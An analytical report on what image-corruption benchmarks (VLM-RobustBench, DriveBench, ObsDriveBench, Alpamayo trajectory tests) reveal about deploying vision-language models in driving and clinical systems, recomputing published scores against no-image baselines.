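# What image-corruption benchmarks show about deploying language-model-based driving and clinical systems

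## Corruption tests, deployed systems and the steps between them

Cameras and medical scanners often produce worse images than those used to train and test models. Fog may lower contrast, water may blur part of a lens, or a patient may move during a scan. Researchers call such a degradation a corruption when no attacker causes it, and they usually simulate it by altering clean images with software. A corruption benchmark measures how much worse a model performs on the altered images. The method comes from image classification, where the ImageNet-C benchmark established it in 2019, and has since spread to vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text.

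Papers that present these benchmarks tend to give deployment as their reason. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) names driving perception and medical diagnostic support among the safety-critical uses of VLMs. But nobody acts on a model's answer to a benchmark question. In deployment, a car follows the path its software plans, and a radiologist signs the report. How much a benchmark score can show about that path or report depends on the steps between the model's answer and the final result.

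### How a corruption benchmark is built

The benchmark builder starts with clean images and questions with known answers. Software makes degraded copies of each image at one or more strengths, called severities, while the questions, answer options and reference answers stay the same. The model answers each question with the clean image and with each degraded copy, and the difference in accuracy is the measured effect.

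The corruptions themselves can be very simple. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, make fog with one line of arithmetic:

I′ = (1 − α) · I + α · 255 · M

Here I is the clean image, M is a smooth random pattern with values between 0 and 1, and 255 is the brightest value a pixel can take. The opacity α varies from image to image between 0.4 and 0.8. When α is 0.6, each pixel keeps 40% of its original value and the haze pattern supplies the rest. The motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line 15 to 34 pixels long. The glare is a bright round spot at a random place.

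VLM-RobustBench shows the method at full scale. It has 42 corruptions at three severities each and 7 on/off changes such as flipping the picture, which makes 133 degraded settings. Saxena and colleagues ran 11 models through them on two question sets: MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests college-level reasoning about figures and diagrams. They also ran every model with the image removed. The score from that run is the no-image baseline, and three quantities follow:

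- drop = clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy
- visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image accuracy
- relative corruption error = drop ÷ visual gain

One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or about 63% of that gain.

Severity levels are not a consistent measure of how distorted an image is or how much a model's score will fall. In the same tests, a mild "glass blur", which shuffles pixels locally, lowered models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while a strong darkening of the picture lowered them by 1.6. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that a severity of "3" can mean very different amounts of distortion even within one benchmark,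 and that two toolkits both offer a "Gaussian blur" whose five levels do not match. A finding that a model tolerates severity-3 fog therefore cannot be converted into metres of visibility.

Video benchmarks use the same method. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) pairs 10,841 groups of questions with corrupted clips, using twelve corruption types at one fixed strength each. It applies weather effects and camera faults to different source videos, so comparing fog with blur also means comparing different footage.

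### What the systems receive and output

A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds an action output to a VLM. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLM that turns the inputs into an internal representation, which an "action head" uses to drive the vehicle. The action head may output a trajectory, which is a sequence of future positions (waypoints), or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. In some designs, a slow VLM instead gives guidance to a fast conventional planner, which draws the path.

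A clinical assistant, in the sense used here, is a language-model-based system that drafts reports, flags findings or answers questions from medical images.

| System | Receives | Outputs | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM in a benchmark | Image and question | Text answer | Nobody; a program grades it |
| Driving VLA | Camera video, the vehicle's recent motion, navigation text | Trajectory or commands, sometimes with written reasoning | The vehicle's controller, often under a driver's supervision |
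| Clinical assistant | Medical images, often with history or earlier reports | Draft report, alert or advice | A clinician who edits, accepts or ignores it, or a patient |

Waymo's robotaxi has the best-documented language component of any driving system on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving VLM trained using Google's Gemini. A separate encoder fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and a decoder uses its output and the VLM's to produce trajectories. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the VLM can contribute a signal to turn around even though the lane may be physically clear. The cars run smaller models, which Waymo distilled from this large one by training them to reproduce its behaviour.

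It is less clear whether other deployed systems rely on a language model. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) system on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). XPENG (2026) calls it a supervised system that goes directly from vision to action. An earlier Gasgoo report, *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, adds that no language model serves as an intermediate translator, though the system still takes in linguistic data. The word "language" in the system's name is therefore weak evidence that it relies on a language model.

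Mercedes-Benz sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA, in China and North America. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive said that Mercedes "with Alpamayo" would reach the road that quarter, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving VLAs, which the company described, as of August, as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", from which developers can distil smaller models. These statements don't make clear whether a language model runs inside the Mercedes. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a newer and much smaller model, is the closest to an in-vehicle Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from pixels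 to trajectory on the company's car computer.

As their clinical example, Saxena and colleagues cite Sellergren and colleagues (2025) on MedGemma, Google's openly available medical VLMs. MedGemma contains a language model, but it is a base on which developers build assistants, and a hospital would deploy one of those assistants.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a car in fog approaches a parked van, and the model plans a path 30 centimetres too close to it. In an open-loop test, the images come from a recorded drive. The evaluator measures the distances between the planned waypoints and the human driver's, and their mean is the average displacement error (ADE). The next image is from the human driver's position, so the model's error doesn't affect it. In a closed-loop test, the car, usually a simulated one, follows the planned path, and the next image is from its new position,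 30 centimetres too close to the van. That image may show the van more clearly and lead the model to correct the path, or it may be from a position absent from the training data and lead to a larger error.

Waymo, which uses closed-loop simulation heavily, likens replaying recorded data to "stepping into a video replay" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can also show different gaps between models. In NVIDIA's own figures, Alpamayo 1.5 and the larger Alpamayo 2 Super differ by half a centimetre in open-loop error (0.916 against 0.911 metres, taking the best of six sampled paths). Their closed-loop scores are 1.37 and 1.50, each plus or minus about 0.1. A question-answering benchmark is further from driving than either test because it involves no path.

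### Five conditions for a result to bear on deployment

For a drop on a corruption benchmark to count as evidence about a deployed system, five things have to hold:

1. The corruption resembles degradation that occurs in use.
2. The score depends on the image.
3. The tested answer is related to the output that someone or something acts on.
4. The error survives the rest of the system, including other sensors, quality checks and human review.
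5. The frequency and the consequences of the condition are known.

Of these steps, researchers have most directly measured the resemblance between synthetic and real corruptions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as, for example, road, car or person. They scored each model on software corruptions and on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across models, the average score under 15 software corruptions correlated with the real-world score at 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The correlation between software and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and it was 0.270 between software brightness changes and real night. Oddly, scores under software frost correlated with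 scores in real fog at 0.680, much more strongly than scores under software fog did.

Even a high correlation of this kind shows only that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the other. It doesn't show how far scores will fall in real conditions, because it would be just as high if real fog lowered every model's score by twice as many points as simulated fog.

One likely reason for fog's poor showing is that real fog hides a far car more than a near one, while the fog formula above contains no distance term. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025) reports a practical consequence: applying a defogging model trained on synthetic fog to real foggy photographs lowered an object detector's score from 37.32% on the untouched photographs to 35.63%. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated fog dataset, advises validating any result on real measurements before transferring it to real fog.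 All of this evidence concerns detection and segmentation, and VLMs could do better or worse.

Dependence on the image is easier to check, because it only takes a run without images. On MMMU-Pro, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% with none. Averaged over all 133 degraded settings, its accuracy rose by about half a point from the clean score. The better explanation is that the image mattered little to begin with, though the average alone could suggest that the model is robust. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in driving questions, which models answered about as well from text alone as with clean images.

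The widest gap in driving benchmarks is in how a model's answers relate to its actions. Mammen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, a model that can both answer questions and plan a 6.4-second path of 64 waypoints, but they tested only its answers. On questions about objects, counts and directions, its accuracy fell from 50.0% on clean images to 47.4% in software-generated fog and 43.6% with blurred patches over the lens. A separate component, the "action expert", draws the path and was not part of that test. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't measure any change in the path, since a model might miscount parked cars and still hold its lane, or name every object correctly and plan a path half a metre off.

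The mismatch is smaller in one respect for Waymo's design, because the VLM contributes semantic information. The company says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and uses its own for high-level "hints". Clinical assistants that output text are closer still to the benchmark format, but a multiple-choice question names the finding to look for, whereas an assistant drafting a report has to mention it unprompted.

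The rest of a deployed system can also provide safeguards. Waymo's cars carry radar, which works through fog and heavy rain that obscure cameras, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Tesla's driver-assistance system uses only cameras, so it has no radar or lidar to fall back on. In supervised systems the last safeguard is the driver, though an imperfect one. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes a test drive on which the Mercedes system turned right a little too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve around the car. In a hospital, the corresponding safeguards are the technician who repeats a blurred scan and the radiologist who looks at the image as well as the draft.

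Multiplying the failure rates of these safeguards works only if the reviewer catches the same share of errors in bad conditions as in good ones. In that case, if the model errs in 10% of cases and review catches nine errors in ten, 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. But fog also obscures the driver's view, and a radiologist who reviews a draft based on a poor scan has to check it against the same scan. Radar is valuable because fog affects it much less than it affects a camera.

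### Frequency, consequences and refusal

Benchmarks barely address the last of the five conditions. An average over corruptions typically gives each setting equal weight, as though enlarged or warped pictures were as common on the road as rain. An illustrative calculation shows why the weights matter.

Suppose a driving system makes an error in 1% of decisions in clear conditions and 10% in fog, and that fog is present for 2% of decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the 9,800 made in clear conditions produce 98 errors and the 200 made in fog produce 20. Fog therefore accounts for about 17% of the 118 errors. A tenfold increase in the error rate would be alarming on a benchmark, but here it raises the overall rate only from 1% to 1.18%.

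Developers could also design the system not to run in fog. They define an operational design domain (the roads, weather and light in which a system is meant to operate), which can exclude fog. The table shows how the result changes.

| Illustrative case | Decisions made | Errors | Error rate | Fog's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 2% of the time | 10,000 | 118 | 1.18% | 17% |
| Fog 20% of the time | 10,000 | 280 | 2.80% | 71% |
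| Fog 2%, system refuses to run in it | 9,800 | 98 | 1.00% | 0% |
| Fog 2%, system recognises four-fifths of it and refuses | 9,840 | 102 | 1.04% | 4% |

With perfect refusal, the 10% figure has no effect on the errors the system makes while running, however accurately a benchmark measures it. Degradation detection, the system's ability to notice that its input has become unreliable and to warn or stop, matters instead. Refusal removes 20 errors here but leaves 200 decisions to someone else, and a car that meets fog halfway through a journey still has to hand over control or stop somewhere safe. If a clinical assistant rejects a blurred scan, the patient needs a repeat or has to wait, which is usually a milder outcome, though not for an emergency patient.

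None of these figures accounts for how much harm each error does. If an error in fog did five times the harm of one in clear weather, perhaps because the car detects an obstacle later and hits it faster, the 20 fog errors would do as much harm as 100 in clear weather. Fog would then account for half of the total harm in the 2% case.

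## Question-answering tests on corrupted driving images

Of the five conditions, driving question sets have most clearly failed to meet the requirement that answers depend on the image. Xie and colleagues showed this with DriveBench, a benchmark they released in January 2025. The version they presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV that October has the same main scores and adds an experiment on restoring the corrupted images.

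### DriveBench

DriveBench's questions come from DriveLM, an earlier question set about nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras. Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments from these drives and 1,261 questions about them. The questions cover perception (what is in the scene and how it is moving), prediction (which objects will matter next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (the car's own speed and steering).

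The 15 corruptions cover weather and light, objects or water on the lens, sensor failures, blur and data-transmission errors. The main results are based on 1,261 original question-answer pairs, of which only 61 are prediction questions. The benchmark's full count of 20,498 pairs is a little misleading because it includes 19,237 extra pairs that mention a corruption or ask about one, most of them reworked from the originals with GPT-4's help.

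Twelve models answered the questions, and another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded each answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ten of the twelve perception scores changed by less than 1.5 points. GPT-4o's score fell from 35.37 to 35.25. People's scores fell much further, from 47.67 to 38.32 on perception and from 69.51 to 54.09 on behaviour.

The human test used just 15 of the 200 moments and only multiple-choice questions. People picked the right answer 93.3% of the time, but their perception score was low because the grading scheme for these questions gives 50 points for the right choice and the rest for an explanation, which they didn't write. Their score therefore can't be compared with the models' scores. The drop in the human score still shows that the corruptions removed details people use.

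Some models' behaviour scores also changed. InternVL2's fell by 13.8 points, nearly as much as the human score, while Phi-3.5's rose by 11.2 points.

Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones. On multiple-choice perception questions, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Phi-3.5 also did slightly better with black images (58.5% against 56.5%). A stable score under fog is therefore very weak evidence of how well those models perceive images.

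Some models did much worse without the images, though. Qwen2-VL-72B dropped from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. On the open-ended prediction questions, several models' scores fell sharply, with Qwen2-VL-72B going from 49.35 points to 5.57. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the no-image score beat the clean-image score in 18, which is a lot for a vision test, but the image helped in the other 30.

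### How models scored without seeing anything

The simplest cause is that some answers are much more common than others. In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour have "going straight" as the answer. A model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on DriveLM got over 90% of that dataset's perception questions right with its visual features set to zero.

DriveBench uses resampled data to reduce the skew, but its supplement shows that "going ahead" is still the right answer to half of the multiple-choice perception questions. The two LLaVA-1.5 models apparently gave that answer every time, so they scored 50% on these questions under every kind of input, which the usual measure counts as perfect robustness.

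The wording of the questions also helps a model guess the answer without seeing the image. A typical question asks how the object at a certain pixel position in a certain camera is moving, and a car in the middle of the front view is probably going ahead. To test this effect, Xie and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn around the object. With black images, which also hide the box, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 56.5% when the questions included coordinates. So for this model, the skew accounts for most of the no-image score and the coordinates add 6.5 points.

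Lenient grading raised the no-image scores further. The grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, received the reference answer and a short description of the object, but no picture. In one example, Qwen2-VL-72B explained its choice of "going ahead" once with a clean image and once with a black one, and both explanations scored 75 out of 100. Each got 10 of the 15 points for awareness of environmental conditions. For open-ended perception answers, 30 of the 100 points are for conciseness, clarity and grammar, which a model can earn without seeing the road. Lenient grading doesn't explain the multiple-choice accuracies, though, because a program can check those against the answer key.

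The way Xie and colleagues selected the questions is a subtler problem. They gave priority to cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, reasoning that these must contain enough visual evidence. But GPT-4o could also get a question right by guessing, so this filter probably let in too many guessable questions. It also removed cases that depend on a turn signal or on movement over several frames. Fog or blur probably destroys small details like these first. Xie and colleagues did keep some questions that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer.

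A corruption can even give the model a clue to the answer. GPT-4o described the car in one artificially blurred picture as "driving fast", which happened to match the reference answer and scored 100.

### Measuring against the no-image score

Subtracting VLM-RobustBench's relative corruption error from 1 gives a better measure, the share of the visual gain that survives:

share retained = (corrupted − no-image) ÷ (clean − no-image)

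Xie and colleagues do not report it, so the last column below is an own calculation from their published scores.

| Model and task | Clean | Corrupted | No image | Corrupted ÷ clean | Share of visual gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.75 | 75.36 | 73.21 | 99.5% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.30 | 49.94 | 49.05 | 97% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, perception | 30.13 | 26.92 | 17.70 | 89% | 74% |
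| LLaVA-NeXT, perception | 24.15 | 19.62 | 13.86 | 81% | 56% |
| InternVL2, behaviour | 54.58 | 40.78 | 20.14 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, perception | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 | 99.7% | Not measurable |

Clean images raised GPT-4o's planning score by only 2.54 points over its score without images. Corrupted images still raised it by 2.15 points, or 85% of that gain, although the total score was 99.5% of its clean value. On perception, GPT-4o scored higher without the image, so there was no gain to retain. The same calculation would give 111%, which is meaningless here even though it looks like an improvement.

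One weakness of this measure is that it is very sensitive to noise when the visual gain is small. If GPT-4o's no-image score on prediction had been one point lower, the share retained would be 58% instead of 40%, and one point higher would make it negative. That row is based on only 61 questions, so I wouldn't rely on the 40% figure.

The other weakness is that when a model declines to answer because the picture is black, its no-image score falls and its visual gain looks bigger, even though declining is the right response. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 23.5% on multiple-choice perception questions, below the 33% that random guessing would give, which suggests that it often declined to choose. If it had guessed and reached a no-image score of 25 on perception, it would retain 37% of its gain rather than 74%, so 74% is probably too high.

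The measure also changes how some of the supplement's other experiments look. With a red box in place of coordinates, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 56.0% of questions correctly on clean images and an average of 52.9% across the 15 corruptions. Xie and colleagues describe this as largely unchanged. But the model scored 50.0% with no image, so the corruptions removed about half of the gain from having one, and snow removed all of it. This is suggestive at best, because the whole gain is only 12 questions out of 200.

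Xie and colleagues also gave the same model two earlier frames along with the current one. Its accuracy rose to 61.0% with clean images and fell to 51.5% with black ones, so the gain from seeing the images grew from 2.5 points to 9.5. They emphasise that the no-image score is still high, which is true, but the model also seems to have made more use of the images once they showed movement.

To check whether their findings generalise, the researchers ran four models on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes labelled with suitable actions. They report that scores on corrupted images again stayed close to scores on clean ones. This is true of LLaVA-1.5, which scored 27.00 on clean images, 27.92 in artificial snow and 17.64 with no image. But Phi-3.5's score fell from 29.09 to 15.66 in snow, almost exactly its no-image score of 15.44, which suggests it got little useful information from the snowy images.

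### Telling the model about the corruption

Xie and colleagues also tested, in two ways, whether models could detect degraded images. In the first test, they mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects on a "snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy on perception questions fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14.3 points. LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 37.0 points for water on the lens. Accuracy fell because models more often replied that they could not determine how an object was moving.

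The benchmark counts these refusals as a loss of accuracy, but they could well be an improvement in a car if the system responds to them safely. They are weak evidence that the models detected the corruption themselves, because a model that relied only on its instructions would also become more cautious on reading the word "snowy". Counting refusals when the prompt mentions snow but the image is clear could help separate these two explanations.

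The second test is stronger because the models had to identify the corruption from the image. GPT-4o averaged 40% accuracy across the five families of corruption, and the best model, Oryx, averaged 52%. Weather corruptions were easier to identify than most other kinds, and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.7% accuracy on them. The two models fine-tuned for driving did worst, at 18% and 19%.

LLaVA-1.5-13B is the clearest example. It recognised blur 79.75% of the time when asked, but its answers to the ordinary perception questions did not reflect this, and it kept answering "going ahead". Xie and colleagues conclude that models acknowledge corruption only when prompted. This seems right for these models, but a model driving a car would need to do so unprompted.

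One remedy is to build the prompt into the system. In the October version, Xie and colleagues had InternVL2 identify the corruption and choose a matching restoration model, which cleaned the image before it went to a conventional object detector. The score of one detector, BEVFormer, rose from 30.64 to 35.44 on corrupted images, compared with 51.71 on clean ones. Nearly all of the gain came from snow, where the score rose from 16.9 to 41.3. On images with a reduced range of colours, restoration made the detector perform worse. The restoration models were also trained on the same kinds of software corruption that they later removed, and the defogging result in the previous section is a reason to doubt that they would work as well on images of real snow.

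### Newer models and their confidence

All the models DriveBench tests date from 2024 or earlier. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a later competition, tests how driving VLMs answer questions under corruptions, sensor degradation and changes of setting, with an emphasis on answers that depend on the scene.

A model can score higher on driving questions without better vision. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 62.61% to 66.85% with example questions, earlier frames and repeated sampling. They reached 67.37% in a second phase that added nuScenes annotations to the prompt. Those annotations describe the objects in the scene, so the model no longer has to find them all in the picture, but a car driving in fog would not have them.

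In the most useful recent test, from October 2026, Mammen and colleagues ran five models of 10 billion parameters or fewer on four question sets. The models were Alpamayo 1.5, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DriveFusionQA-4B, which is fine-tuned for driving questions. They used four corruptions: glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens.

Two of the question sets reveal little. STRIDE-QA asks for distances and directions, and no model got more than 20% right in any condition. Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions, so each one is worth two points. The interesting contrast is between the other two. DrivingVQA draws on the French driving-theory test, while NuScenes-QA-mini asks models to count, identify and compare objects across several cameras. The effect of glare on accuracy was very different:

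| Model | DrivingVQA, clean → glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 29.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 → 54.7 | 38.0 → 29.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 → 52.8 | 44.5 → 37.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 45.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 36.4 |

The most likely reason is that the questions differ in how much they depend on the image. Driving-theory questions depend partly on knowing the rules, which a model can often apply without a good view of the road. But a model has to see parked cars to count them, and a white spot on the image may cover several.

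The way the software makes glare could also contribute. The glare spot's radius is between 150 and 300 pixels, whatever the size of the image. A mid-range spot adds at least half of full brightness out to about 305 pixels from its centre (calculated here from the formula). If the spot lies wholly inside the frame, that area covers a fifth of a full-size nuScenes image (1,600 by 900 pixels), but only a twentieth of an image twice as wide and twice as high. Each camera view also seems to get its own spot, as though the sun were shining from every side of the car.

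The fog results help a little in choosing between these explanations, because fog covers the whole picture whatever its size. Fog lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy by 0.5 points on DrivingVQA and by 1.5 on NuScenes-QA-mini. It did more harm on the object questions, but the difference is far too small to account for the gap in glare. Mammen and colleagues did not include a no-image run on both sets, which would show how much each depends on the pictures and is needed to calculate the share retained. Still, a fall of 12.6 points makes it hard to believe that Qwen3.5 was answering the nuScenes questions from text alone.

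DriveBench's main scores leave out calibration. On NuScenes-QA-mini, Qwen3.5's expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 49.5 points with clean images and 63.4 in glare.

If a model is overconfident throughout, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. For Qwen3.5, this is about 92% with clean images and 93% in glare (again this report's own calculation), even though its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%. The same calculation gives 93% for Gemma4 in both conditions. A system that relied on this confidence to decide when to slow down would get no warning in glare.

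A model can be overconfident and still be useful if its confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Mammen and colleagues tested this with a separate uncertainty score that accounts for how much the answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. They report how often the score ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 50% is chance. For LLaVA-OneVision on NuScenes-QA-mini, this fell from 64.7% with clean images to 52.1% in glare. DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose slightly under all four corruptions while its ranking got worse, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. Alpamayo 1.5's ranking improved from near chance (51.7%) with clean images to 60.5% with patches on the lens, even as its accuracy fell.

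The study also tested a possible fix, Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses a model's own attention to highlight the parts of the image that seem relevant. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on DrivingVQA by about 7 points, with or without corruption, but made the model's confidence less reliable. It lowered Alpamayo's accuracy on STRIDE-QA. The method usually adds up to a second per question, and up to three in the worst case, which is much too slow for driving.

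Mammen and colleagues took their image-corruption methods from Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)* applies 20 of them to scenes without the usual road structure. USB gives planning questions more weight, based on a ranking by experts. This sensibly improves on counting every question equally, though the images are still artificially degraded.

### Driving questions in real bad weather

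Several newer test sets use photographs and video of real bad weather. *AD2-Bench* (2025) has 10,000 real-road images of adverse weather and complex scenes, and experts wrote out the full chain of reasoning for 5,406 of its samples. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 509 dashcam-style clips, some with snow and some without. The models recognised winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy, but accidents with only 51% to 79%, depending on the model.

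That is a useful warning against assuming that a model that recognizes bad weather is also competent in it. It doesn't measure the effect of snow, however, because these models may find accidents just as hard to spot on a dry road.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the real-weather sets and tests the strongest general models. It has over 13,000 questions built from about 1,300 moments in K-Radar, a driving dataset recorded in conditions that include fog, rain, sleet and snow. Models receive the camera image along with lidar and radar readings drawn as overhead maps. The questions cover how well each sensor can observe an object, where things are, and what the risks are and how to respond to them.

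| Model | Judging what each sensor can observe | Choosing a cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.9% | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3% | 99.6% | 56.8% | 42.5% |

Yan and colleagues take this to mean that models recognise the need for caution without understanding what is dangerous. I think that is plausible, but I am as suspicious of the near-perfect scores for cautious action as I am of those for "going ahead" in DriveLM. If slowing down is almost always the right option, a model could score well by choosing it every time, whatever the image shows. Testing the models without images would settle this too, but the published results don't include such a test.

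Gemini's lead may also be overstated, because Gemini helped to write the test. Two open models, InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, drafted the questions and their underlying labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined both. People with doctoral-level training checked every question, so the answers are probably mostly correct, but a model may still find it easier to answer questions that it helped to write. Gemini scored 88.0% on the spatial questions, against 61.0% for GPT-5. Both models have since been superseded, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

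Yan and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim of a clear gap between normal and bad weather on questions about what a sensor can observe. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 53.6% in sleet. Gemini scored 56.2% in normal weather and did best in fog, at 57.4%. Seven of nine off-the-shelf models did best in some kind of bad weather. That count excludes Alpamayo 1.5 and Perception-R1, whose weather figures are identical to the last digit and so probably include a copying error.

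This doesn't mean that sleet improves a model's vision, because the sleet and clear-weather images come from different drives, with different objects and questions. An object that clearly can't be seen may also be easier to classify than one that is half visible. Software corruption avoids the mismatch between drives because the clean and foggy images show the same scene. None of these question sets combines real weather with clean images of the same scene.

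Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DriveBench's artificially degraded images, each of which is paired with a clean version of the same image. Its accuracy on perception questions was 42.8% on clean images, 41.5% in fog and 36.2% in the dark. On planning questions, its accuracy was 46.2%, 45.1% and 40.4% respectively. The newer model's accuracy changed only slightly in software-generated fog, as it did for the original twelve models, and fell more in the dark.

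Adding lidar and radar maps to the camera image raised the same model's average on ObsDriveBench's spatial questions only slightly, from 44.4% to 48.9%. This probably understates what radar can do in a car, because a VLM with no training on such maps has to read them as pictures, whereas Waymo's system has a purpose-built encoder.

Alpamayo's 14.3% in the first column is hard to interpret. Most of those questions concern three levels of visibility, so guessing should score about a third. Either the model chooses a wrong option disproportionately often or it often fails to give a usable answer, and neither would be much evidence about its vision. Its 42.5% for judging trajectories is also weak evidence about its driving, because the action expert isn't used to answer questions.

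## Planned trajectories under corrupted camera input

Trajectory tests score the path a model plans, which is much closer to what a car acts on than an answer about parked cars is. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran such a test on Alpamayo R1, a predecessor of the Alpamayo 1.5 model that Mammen and colleagues later tested with questions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj both work for NVIDIA, which makes the model.

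### Alpamayo R1 in noise, darkness and fog

Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters and takes several camera views and the car's recent motion as input. Like Alpamayo 1.5, it plans 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds. It also outputs a short explanation, such as "slowing down because the car ahead is braking".

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight perturbations. These were random noise at four strengths, darkening to 40% of normal brightness, brightening to 160%, and two levels of software fog, which they equate with visibility of about 500 and 100 metres. They compared each explanation with the one for the clean images and counted it as changed if any word differed.

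| Perturbation | ADE (clean: 2.00 m) | Explanations changed | Paths deviating by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Bright | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

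The heaviest noise raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 0.30 metres, or 15%. The model still kept most of its advantage over a baseline that assumes the car continues straight at its current speed, which has an ADE of 6.32 metres. In the dark condition, 39% of the explanations changed, but the ADE rose by only 0.05 metres, which was not statistically significant.

The error rose by more than the average in some situations where a car has to respond to something it sees. Under the heaviest noise, it rose by up to 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when following another vehicle.

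Most of the smaller increases are hard to distinguish from variation between runs. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model again for a later experiment with nominally the same settings, its error under σ = 30 noise fell from 2.07 metres to 1.97, below the clean error. Six of the eight increases in the table are smaller than this 0.10-metre difference. The error under heavy fog was 2.09 metres both times, so fog's small effect may well be real.

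### The size of a "5-metre" deviation

The paper's main finding is that the path planned from degraded images deviates more from the path planned from clean ones when the explanation also changes. The mean deviation was 4.13 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.82 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that stable explanations are a good proxy for safe planning.

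These numbers are much less alarming than they look, because they don't appear to be ordinary distances. The paper defines the deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between the two trajectories. Over 64 waypoints, that is

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where d₁ is the distance between the two paths at the first waypoint, and so on. If the paths are the same distance apart at every waypoint, the formula gives eight times that distance.

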